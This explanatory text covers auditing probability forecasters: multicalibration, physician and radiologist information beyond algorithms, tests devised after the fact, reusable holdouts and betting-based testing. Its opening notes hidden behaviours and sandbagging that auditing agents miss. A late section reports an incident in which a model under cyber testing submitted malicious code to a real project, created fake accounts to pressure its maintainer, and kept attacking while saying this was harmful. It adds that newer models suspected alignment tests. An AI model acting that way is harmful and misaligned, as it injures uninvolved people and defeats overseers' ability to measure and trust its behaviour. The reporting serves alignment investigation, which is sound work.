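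Part of the problem was how the agent used its tools. Making models more honest often led them to admit faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. In another case, a tool showed activity related to a model's habit of writing code that only appeared to solve problems, but the agent asked general questions about programming and missed the habit. A more capable auditor might benefit more from the same access.

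It is also unclear how far these results apply to behaviours that nobody trained into a model on purpose. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results can vary greatly with the training method. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that narrow training leaves traces that make hidden behaviours easier to find, while Taylor and colleagues warn that sandbagging may be harder to detect when a model is directly trained to do it than when it arises by accident.

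## Facts the forecaster never had

Access to a forecaster's code can reveal everything the program computes from its inputs, but not a fact missing from those inputs. For example, blood thinners raise the risk of severe bleeding, but a patient's record may not show whether the patient takes them. If two patients have identical records and the same forecast, every test gives them the same weight, even if only one takes blood thinners.

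A new calculation on the old inputs differs from a new fact because it uses only information the forecaster already had. Suppose researchers discover that the ratio of two lab values predicts complications. If the records contain both values, the ratio is a function of the context, so a wide class of tests may have included some based on the ratio from the start.

### A bias that the old inputs cannot reveal

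Suppose a hospital forecasts a 0.3 probability of complications for each of 1,000 patients. The true rate is 0.3 in every group defined by their records, so the forecasts are unbiased, apart from chance, on every test that uses only the records. A new blood measurement, unrelated to anything in the records, then splits the patients in half.

| Half | True rate | Sum of forecasts | Expected complications | Bias | Bias per patient |
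|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low measurement, 500 patients | 0.1 | 150 | 50 | +100 | +0.2 |
| High measurement, 500 patients | 0.5 | 150 | 250 | −100 | −0.2 |

Even perfect multicalibration on the old inputs does not help. A method that uses only the records gives both halves the same average forecast $v$, because the records are unrelated to the measurement. The average biases are $v - 0.1$ and $v - 0.5$, which differ by 0.4, so at least one of them is 0.2 or more in size. A forecaster who sees the measurement can remove both biases, which lowers the expected squared error from 0.21 to 0.17.

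### Testing whether physicians know more

People who handle cases often know things the records leave out. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, tested this with 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with gastrointestinal bleeding. Physicians decided whether to admit each patient. The researchers treated an admission as a prediction of an adverse outcome, meaning urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of discharge.

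They compared these decisions with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk based on nine inputs such as blood pressure, haemoglobin and sex. They paired patients with the same nine inputs, randomly swapped the physicians' decisions within pairs, and recounted the errors. If the physicians knew nothing relevant beyond the inputs, swapping would not systematically change the number of errors. A swap changes that number only if the physicians admitted just one of the two patients and just one had an adverse outcome.

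| Pairs compared | Pairs in which a swap matters | Physicians admitted the right patient | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 5 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 13 | 12 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 23 | 21 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 42 | below 0.001 |

The physicians added this information even though their decisions were right for only 55 percent of patients. Admitting everyone with a score above 7 would have been right for 79 percent, but it would have missed 27 percent of the adverse outcomes, while the physicians missed about 1 percent.

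The missing information may simply be the exact values of haemoglobin and other measurements, which the physicians could see but the score sorts into a few bands. The definition of the outcome may also explain part of the result, since only patients in hospital can receive urgent treatment there. Counting discharged patients who return reduces this problem but may not remove it.

### Groups that no algorithm in a class can separate

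Exact matches are rare in richer data such as X-rays. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, look instead for groups of cases that a class $F$ of models cannot tell apart. They call a set of cases $S$ indistinguishable, up to a small error $\alpha$, if

$$\big|\operatorname{Cov}(f(X), Y \mid X \in S)\big| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } f \in F ,$$

where $X$ is the recorded input and $Y$ the outcome. The covariance measures how closely a model's predictions track the outcomes within the set. Multicalibration provides such sets, because one can group together all cases with the same forecast. If some model could still separate high-risk from low-risk cases among those with a forecast of 0.3, the forecasts would be biased on a test weighted by that model's predictions.

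Within each group, one can then predict the outcome from the expert's judgment $\hat Y$ alone, using a fitted straight line. For every model $f$ in the class, the squared errors within the group satisfy

$$\text{error using the expert} + 4\operatorname{Cov}(Y, \hat Y)^2 \le \text{error of } f + 2\alpha .$$

In the example with the blood measurement, all 1,000 patients form one group. A physician who knows the measurement might say 1 for the high half and 0 for the low half. The covariance of the physician's answers with the outcome is then 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.1. The guaranteed improvement is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, which is the full reduction from 0.21 to 0.17.

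An expert can achieve such an improvement with a new fact or by reading the old inputs better. In one experiment by the same researchers, the improvement must have come from better reading, because three radiologists and eight leading algorithms looked for a collapsed lung in the same 500 chest X-rays. The majority vote of five other radiologists served as the correct answer. Overall, the three radiologists did no better than the algorithms.

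On 148 of the images, however, all eight algorithms classified the lung as collapsed. The reported rates imply that they were right about 106 patients and wrong about 42. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but missed 17 of the 106, getting 107 right in total, one more than the algorithms. That radiologist's opinion is more useful as an input to a forecast than as a replacement for the algorithms' answer, because 79 percent of the patients the radiologist called positive had a collapsed lung, compared with 49 percent of the others. Since the radiologists saw only the images, a wider class of image models could in principle capture whatever they noticed.

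In a second experiment, people looked at photographs of groups and predicted whether each group had solved an escape-room puzzle. An algorithm made the same prediction from 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people. The researchers made the algorithm approximately multicalibrated for decision trees with up to five levels of questions. It was right 72.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.3 percent for the best set of human participants. But among photographs with similar forecasts from the algorithm, the human predictions were still correlated with success. The people may have used facts that the 33 features omit.

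### Combining physicians and algorithms

The follow-up *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the bleeding patients from the 2023 study, so it is not an independent replication. The 2,893 training patients fell into 669 sets with identical inputs, most too small to study separately. Multicalibration for decision trees with up to three levels reduced these to seven groups. Among the 724 test patients, the physicians' decisions were still correlated with outcomes within such groups.

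But adding the physicians' decisions lowered the squared error only slightly, from 0.1442 to 0.1362, and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also considered a policy that would consult physicians in only one of the seven groups and automate 86 percent of decisions. It would admit 53.6 percent of the patients without an adverse outcome, compared with 77.0 percent for the physicians. However, it would catch only 97.4 percent of adverse outcomes, and guidelines call for at least 99 percent.

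*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapts the swap test to college advising at Georgia State University, using data on 424 students and 3,507 meetings. Of 20 kinds of advice, five were significantly associated with grades or continued enrolment among students with similar records. These five made up 67 percent of all the advice given, and the researchers describe them as potentially using information unavailable to an algorithm.

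This is weaker evidence than the hospital data. The p-values, corrected for multiple tests, were between 0.04 and 0.05. The matching used information from enrolment, so the advisers' advantage may come partly from knowing later grades, which an algorithm could also use. Advice can also change the outcome, and students who plan to return may be more likely to ask for help with a schedule. Schechtman and colleagues prove that observational data alone cannot distinguish such explanations from expert targeting. The advisers' notes do show that they used unrecorded facts. One adviser found nearby classrooms for a student whose medical condition made long walks impossible.

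### When only the expert can see the fact

An expert's forecasts can sometimes stand in for a fact that is hard to record. *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (Tang and Zhang, 2026) gives an example with three equally common kinds of case. One calibrated expert forecasts 0.3 for kinds 1 and 2 and 0.7 for kind 3. Another forecasts 0.1 for kind 1 and 0.6 for kinds 2 and 3. Kinds 1 and 2 have an average rate of 0.3, and kind 1 has a rate of 0.1, so the rate for kind 2 must be 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5. Combining the experts therefore splits the forecast of 0.3 into 0.1 and 0.5 without any new outcomes. But this requires exactly calibrated experts and someone who knows how each expert's forecasts depend on the kind of case.

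Exchanging forecasts can also fail completely. In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe two people who each see one random bit and forecast an outcome that is 1 if the bits differ. Both forecast 0.5 and agree at once, although together they could predict every outcome. Collina and colleagues prove that a conversation succeeds under a condition that rules out this case: whenever a model using both people's information beats a constant forecast, some model using only one person's information also beats it, at least slightly.

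If experts add information, recording what they know may be worthwhile. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) proposes ways to measure the value of such information, partly to help decide when to collect more data.

### Adding the fact to the context

To use new domain knowledge, the hospital must first record the new fact for each patient before making the forecast, so that the fact becomes part of the context. It then needs labelled cases, which are patients for whom both the fact and the outcome are known. Earlier patients count only if someone can still establish the fact for them. The forecaster then adds tests that use the fact and starts their accounts at zero, so the guarantee for these tests covers only later forecasts.

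An online forecaster can collect labelled cases as it goes. Suppose it uses defensive forecasting with one test for each half of the patients. Because each patient belongs to only one half, the total bias in either half is at most $\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ patients. An average bias of 0.2 in one half would give a total of $0.1n$, which exceeds $\sqrt{n}$ once $n$ is above 100, so a bias that large is ruled out from then on. Ruling out an average bias of 0.02 takes more than 10,000 patients.

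### How many labelled cases an overseer needs

An overseer may want to know whether a new fact matters before changing the forecaster. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an average bias of $b$, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the overseer needs about

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2\, \frac{p(1-p)}{b^2}$$

labelled cases in the group, where $p$ is the forecast. The table uses $p = 0.3$. For 1,000 groups, 4.06 replaces 1.96 to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 percent.

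| What the overseer checks | Bias of 0.2 | Bias of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| One group, chosen in advance | 41 in the group | 4,100 in the group |
| 1,000 groups | 126 in each group | 12,600 in each group |
| One group with 5 percent of patients | 820 patients in total | 82,000 patients in total |

Learning new multicalibrated forecasts can take far more data than detecting one bias. A bias of 0.02 in half the population is a multicalibration error of $\varepsilon = 0.01$. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), learning forecasts with error $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ cases for a fixed set of groups, but about $1/\varepsilon^3$ if the number of groups may grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. For this example, that means 10,000 cases or a million, leaving out constants and logarithms. Even with fixed groups, a new yes-or-no fact can double the number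 of combinations of groups, and with it the known bound on the amount of data.

A class too large to list can require even more cases. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* gives a method that searches the class with an optimizer and needs about $d/\varepsilon^3$ cases, where $d$ is the VC dimension. With $d = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is 100 million cases, compared with about 2 million for a learner with enough computing time to list a cover of the class.

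### When the forecaster has already inferred the fact

A forecaster that never recorded the new fact may still pass a test of it. For instance, a record of certain heart conditions may suggest that a patient takes blood thinners. Suppose the old inputs identify the correct half of the patients 90 percent of the time. A forecaster that uses this clue correctly predicts 0.46 for patients who probably belong to the high half and 0.14 for the others. The average forecast in the true high half is then about 0.43, so the size of the bias there falls from 0.2 to about 0.07, and it would fall to zero if the clue were perfect.

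The theorem about the old tests does not show which of these cases applies. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, note that no method can guarantee multicalibration on unrecorded groups without data on who belongs to them. They do give a bound for when someone has measured how well the inputs predict membership. If the guess is wrong for a share $e$ of people, the calibration error on the true group is at most the error on the guessed group plus

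$$\min\big(e, \sqrt{e \times \text{the forecaster's mean squared error}}\big) .$$

Computing this bound requires one sample with the inputs and the fact, and another with the inputs and the outcomes. The two samples can cover different people, which helps when outcomes take years to appear. But if the inputs contain no information about the fact, as with the blood measurement, the guess is wrong half the time and the added term is about 0.32. The actual error on each half is only 0.1, so the bound is too loose to be useful.

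Bharti and colleagues tried the method on 127,118 chest X-rays, withholding the patients' race and sex from the forecaster. Programs that predicted group membership from the images were wrong for 2.7 percent of patients when identifying women and 3.9 percent when identifying Black patients. For one model, using the predicted groups to correct the forecasts lowered the bound on the worst error from 0.42 to 0.13. These bounds apply to errors averaged over all patients, so a group that makes up less than 13 percent of patients could never have an error above 0.13, and the bound provides no information about groups that small.

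## Judging logged forecasts with tests invented later

An auditor who thinks of a new test will often want to try it first on existing forecasts. Suppose the auditor has a log of 10,000 rounds, with the context, forecast and outcome of each, and a test that nobody had thought of while the forecaster was running. The auditor can compute the bias in seconds, but how to interpret it depends on whether the test belongs to the class covered by the forecaster's guarantee, and on whether the auditor used the outcomes to choose the test.

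### A test inside the guaranteed class

The guarantee applies to any test in the class, no matter when or why the auditor picked it. With a million tests and ten ranges of forecasts, the standard algorithm keeps the largest bias over 10,000 rounds below about 1,160 on average. A bias of 2,000 would suggest a fault in the program or the log, or an adversary who could see the forecaster's random draws.

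A bias of 600 is within the algorithm's guarantee, but it is much larger than chance would produce if the forecasts were the true probabilities. The auditor can therefore conclude that the forecasts were not the true probabilities.

### A test written without looking at the outcomes

Outside the class, the guarantee sets no limit, and the auditor needs a statistical argument. The hypothesis to test is that each outcome occurred with its forecast probability, given everything known beforehand. If the auditor wrote the test without using the outcomes, and the test selects at most $n$ rounds, then under this hypothesis

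$$\Pr\big[\,|B(g)| \ge b\,\big] \le 2e^{-2b^2/n} .$$

For a test that selects 5,000 rounds, the probability of a bias of 96 or more is at most about 5 percent. This holds even if the outcomes depend on one another, because the hypothesis already accounts for the earlier rounds.

Whether a test counts a round must depend only on facts that were settled before the outcome. An auditor can violate this condition without looking at the recorded outcomes. For example, a test on "patients who stayed more than ten days" uses a fact recorded after surgery, and complications lengthen the stay.

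Vovk argues that anyone who issues probabilities as statements about the world should agree in advance on how others will test them. The forecaster and the auditor can agree in advance on a procedure for handling new tests, even though they cannot agree to a test before it exists.

### A test fitted to the outcomes

Most late tests come from people who have looked at the record. Suppose all 10,000 outcomes are fair coin flips and every forecast is 0.5, so the forecasts are perfect. An auditor tries a million arbitrary tests, each covering half the rounds, and reports the worst. For one such test the bias has a standard deviation of about 35. For the worst of $N$ tests, the average size of the bias can be as high as

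$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}\ln(2N)} ,$$

which is about 190 for a million tests, or 0.04 per selected round. (This is a ceiling. Tests that each select a random half typically peak near 140, because they overlap.) A bias that would be alarming on a single test is normal for the worst of a million.

The rule "rounds where the outcome was 1" gives a bias of about −2,500, or −0.5 per round. As in the earlier example with 1,000 coin flips, this proves nothing about the forecasts.

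The simplest correction is to require a larger bias when the auditor could have picked from more tests. With $N$ possible tests and a chosen test that selects $n$ rounds, the chance of a false alarm stays below 5 percent if the auditor raises an alarm only when the bias reaches $\sqrt{(n/2)\ln(40N)}$. The table gives this threshold for tests that select 5,000 rounds.

| Tests the auditor could have picked | Bias needed | Per selected round |
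|---|---|---|
| One, written without the outcomes | 96 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 163 | 0.03 |
| 1 million | 209 | 0.04 |
| All formulas of 20 characters | 489 | 0.10 |
| All formulas of 200 characters | 1,520 | 0.30 |
| All lists of rounds | 4,164 | 0.83, which is impossible |

The two rows on formulas assume an alphabet of 100 symbols. An auditor can choose a formula after reading the whole record, but the guarantee is weaker for longer formulas. The language must be fixed beforehand, since otherwise the auditor could add a symbol that means "the rounds that ended in 1".

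Counting is harder when an auditor searches by hand, because the count must include tests the auditor would have tried if earlier results had been different. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, bound this number by the amount of information the auditor has received. An auditor who uses a given search method and has learned $k$ bits from the data can have reached at most $2^k$ different tests. Twenty bits therefore count the same as a list of about a million tests.

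### Splitting the record by time

An auditor can avoid counting the tests tried by searching only part of the record. Suppose the auditor chooses a test using the first 6,000 rounds, writes it down, and applies it once to the last 4,000. If the test selects half of those 4,000 rounds, the threshold is a total bias of 61, however many tests the auditor tried earlier. A real error of 0.04 per round would be detected about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 40 percent when using the whole record and correcting for a million tests. But the auditor must first pick the right test, and a chance pattern in the first 6,000 rounds may look as strong as a real error.

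The auditor should split the rounds by time. A random split would put outcomes from the same week, or even the same patient, in both the part used for searching and the part used for checking.

If the test finds no bias in the later forecasts, the auditor has learned only that the error doesn't appear to have continued. The earlier bias may still have been real, because the forecaster may have been updated in between.

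### The reusable holdout

If an auditor checks one test on the last 4,000 rounds and uses the result to design another, the auditor is searching those rounds too. Dwork and colleagues showed the danger in a simulation with 10,000 cases to search and another 10,000 held back, all with random labels. From 10,000 features, their analyst picked up to 500 whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, and combined them into a classifier. The classifier was right on more than 63 percent of the held-back cases, although no classifier could be expected to do better than 50 percent on new cases.

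Their remedy, the reusable holdout, puts a program between the auditor and the held-back cases:

1. The auditor computes an average on the open cases, such as the average error on a test (rescaled to lie between 0 and 1).
2. The program computes the same average on the hidden cases and compares the two.
3. If they differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04 with a little random noise added, the program returns the value from the open cases. The auditor learns only that the two roughly agree.
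4. If they differ by more, the program returns the hidden value with noise and subtracts 1 from a budget. When the budget is used up, it stops answering.

The noise hides the influence of any single case, so the auditor can't gradually fit a test to the hidden cases. There is a limit on how many tests can give different results on the open and hidden cases, and it can grow almost as fast as the square of the number of hidden cases. Tests whose results agree don't count toward this limit, and their number can be exponential in the number of hidden cases. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes the limit as a weakness and proposes a version that answers only yes or no.

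In the experiment, the method prevented the false result and still found a good classifier when 20 of the features carried real information. The proven guarantee requires far more data. With the theorem's constants, answering 1,000 tests to within 0.04 on a budget of ten would require more than 100 million hidden cases. Dwork and colleagues note that these constants are not meant for direct use.

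The theorem also assumes that the cases are independent draws from one population, which is rarely true of a log. Another of their methods answers only yes or no and relies on counting the bits in those answers, which works for any distribution. Suppose the hidden part is the later part of the log, and the program stops after 1,000 questions or ten alarms. There are then about $2.7 \times 10^{23}$ possible sequences of answers. To allow for all of them, the alarm threshold for a test that selects 5,000 hidden rounds should be a total bias of about 400, or 0.08 per round.

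### Betting through the log

A third approach lets the auditor change the test after every round. A program reveals the log in order, and the auditor bets against each forecast before seeing its outcome, as in Vovk's testing protocol. *Model-X Sequential Testing for Conditional Independence via Testing by Betting* (2022) describes the stake as toy money. The auditor's wealth changes by

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\big(1 + \lambda_t\,(y_t - p_t)\big) ,$$

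where $\lambda_t$ is positive if the auditor thinks the forecast is too low, negative if it seems too high, and zero on rounds the current test leaves out. It must be small enough that wealth never becomes negative.

If the forecasts are right, the auditor's wealth has at most a 5 percent chance of ever growing twentyfold, as in that protocol. The auditor can stop as soon as this happens. *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (2023) explains that the limit on false alarms holds for any stopping rule. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) develops tests of this kind for calibration and applies them to weather forecasts.

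Suppose the forecasts are 0.5 but the event happens 54 percent of the time on the rounds a test selects. An auditor who bets with $\lambda = 0.16$ gains 8 percent of current wealth when the outcome is 1 and loses 8 percent when it is 0. Wealth typically grows twentyfold in about 940 selected rounds.

An auditor who loses money on failed tests automatically needs more evidence from later ones. If half the money is gone, the remaining half has to grow fortyfold, which takes about 1,150 selected rounds. An auditor who starts with a million candidate tests can divide the money equally among them, and the right one then needs about 5,250 rounds. As with the correction for the number of tests, the number of extra rounds depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates.

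The method fails if the auditor already knows the outcomes, for example from reading the whole log or, if the auditor is an AI, from its training data. Such an auditor can instead start betting on new forecasts, whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

### If an adversary chose the outcomes

Only the guarantee for the class survives an adversary intact. The table shows what each method needs.

| Method | Assumption about the outcomes | What is left if they are adversarial |
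|---|---|---|
| Guarantee for tests in the class | None | The full guarantee |
| Correction for the number of tests, split by time, yes-or-no answers, betting | None beyond the hypothesis under test, that outcomes follow the forecast probabilities | Evidence against that hypothesis, and the bias on the record |
| Reusable holdout with noisy averages | Independent cases from one population | The averages on the record, without the guarantee that they hold for new cases |

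We learn little from rejecting the hypothesis in this setting. Suppose an adversary knows a test outside the class and sets the outcome to 1 on every round the test selects. A forecaster who predicts 0.5 on those rounds will fail the test, but may have had no way to anticipate the pattern. The adversary can also drop the pattern as soon as the auditor discovers it. Perdomo and Recht stress that nothing computed from past outcomes can show that later ones will resemble them. Anyone who corrects a model because of a test invented later is separately assuming that they will.

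### What the log must contain

A log made for billing or for a yearly accuracy report may be useless for a test invented later. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes a recent test that checks a sequence of forecasts of the same event, such as rain on Saturday as predicted on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. If the forecasts are calibrated in the required sense, nobody can use the earlier ones to predict whether the next revision will raise or lower the probability on average. An auditor can't check this if the log contains only Wednesday's forecast.

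The following list is an inference from the tests discussed so far.

| What to store | Why a later test may need it |
|---|---|
| The context as it stood at the time | Later corrections to a file may reveal the outcome |
| The forecast before rounding, and the random draw | A computed forecast of 0.89 may have been announced as 0.90 or 0.85 |
| Every revision, with its time | Tests of how forecasts change |
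| The model version | An error may have begun with an update |
| The model's weights and code | Queries about altered cases, and tests that read activations |
| Instructions and the results of any tools the model used | Reconstructing the situation for a replay |
| What people did because of the forecast | Their actions may have changed the outcome |
| Tests already tried, with their results | Corrections for the number of tests |

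With the stored weights, an auditor can run the old model on an old case and also on a changed version of it.

### Replaying a stored scenario

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, used a replay to investigate a July 2026 incident. AISI had been testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The model had described its targets as simulated.

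In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether the model would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was real. Nobody had planned to ask this, and they couldn't answer it from the original transcript. They took the stored transcript up to just before the attack and had it condensed into a summary, as happens routinely in long tasks. They then added facts to the summary, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The model resumed the task from the edited summary, while a simulator without internet access supplied the results of its actions. In separate runs, the investigators asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

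The added facts changed the model's answers much more than its behaviour. After about four additions, it usually said that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every observed run, even with 16 additions. An explicit instruction in the summary not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. Most of the other models tested also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm.

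The investigators chose this scenario because something had gone wrong in it, so replaying it couldn't show how common the behaviour was. They needed new cases to measure that, just as an auditor needs new rounds to check a test fitted to old outcomes. They generated 100 other simulated scenarios, and Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 percent of runs. The rates for seven other models ranged from 0 to 32 percent.

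In a replay, unlike in an ordinary log, the model may notice that the situation is artificial and behave differently. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay results for this reason. Newer Anthropic models attacked less often in the 100 scenarios, but they were also more likely to suspect a test of their alignment, so the investigators could not tell how much the models' behaviour had really improved. The problem is smaller for a simple forecasting program, which computes the same probability from the same input whether or not anyone is testing it.

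### After a forecaster fails a late test

Suppose an auditor finds a test on which the forecasts were too low by 0.07 in the first 6,000 rounds and by 0.04 in the last 4,000. The auditor picked the test because the error in the first 6,000 rounds was large, so 0.07 is probably an exaggeration, and 0.04 is the better guide for a correction.

Overseers can now raise later forecasts by 0.04 on the rounds the test selects, or add the test to an online forecaster's class and start the test's account at zero.

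Neither step repairs decisions people made with the old forecasts. A hospital that sent patients home because their forecasts were too low can use the finding to decide whom to call back, but that new decision needs a forecast based on each patient's current condition. The hospital should also leave the old forecasts unchanged in the log, because if it overwrote them with corrected ones, the next auditor would be testing forecasts that nobody used.
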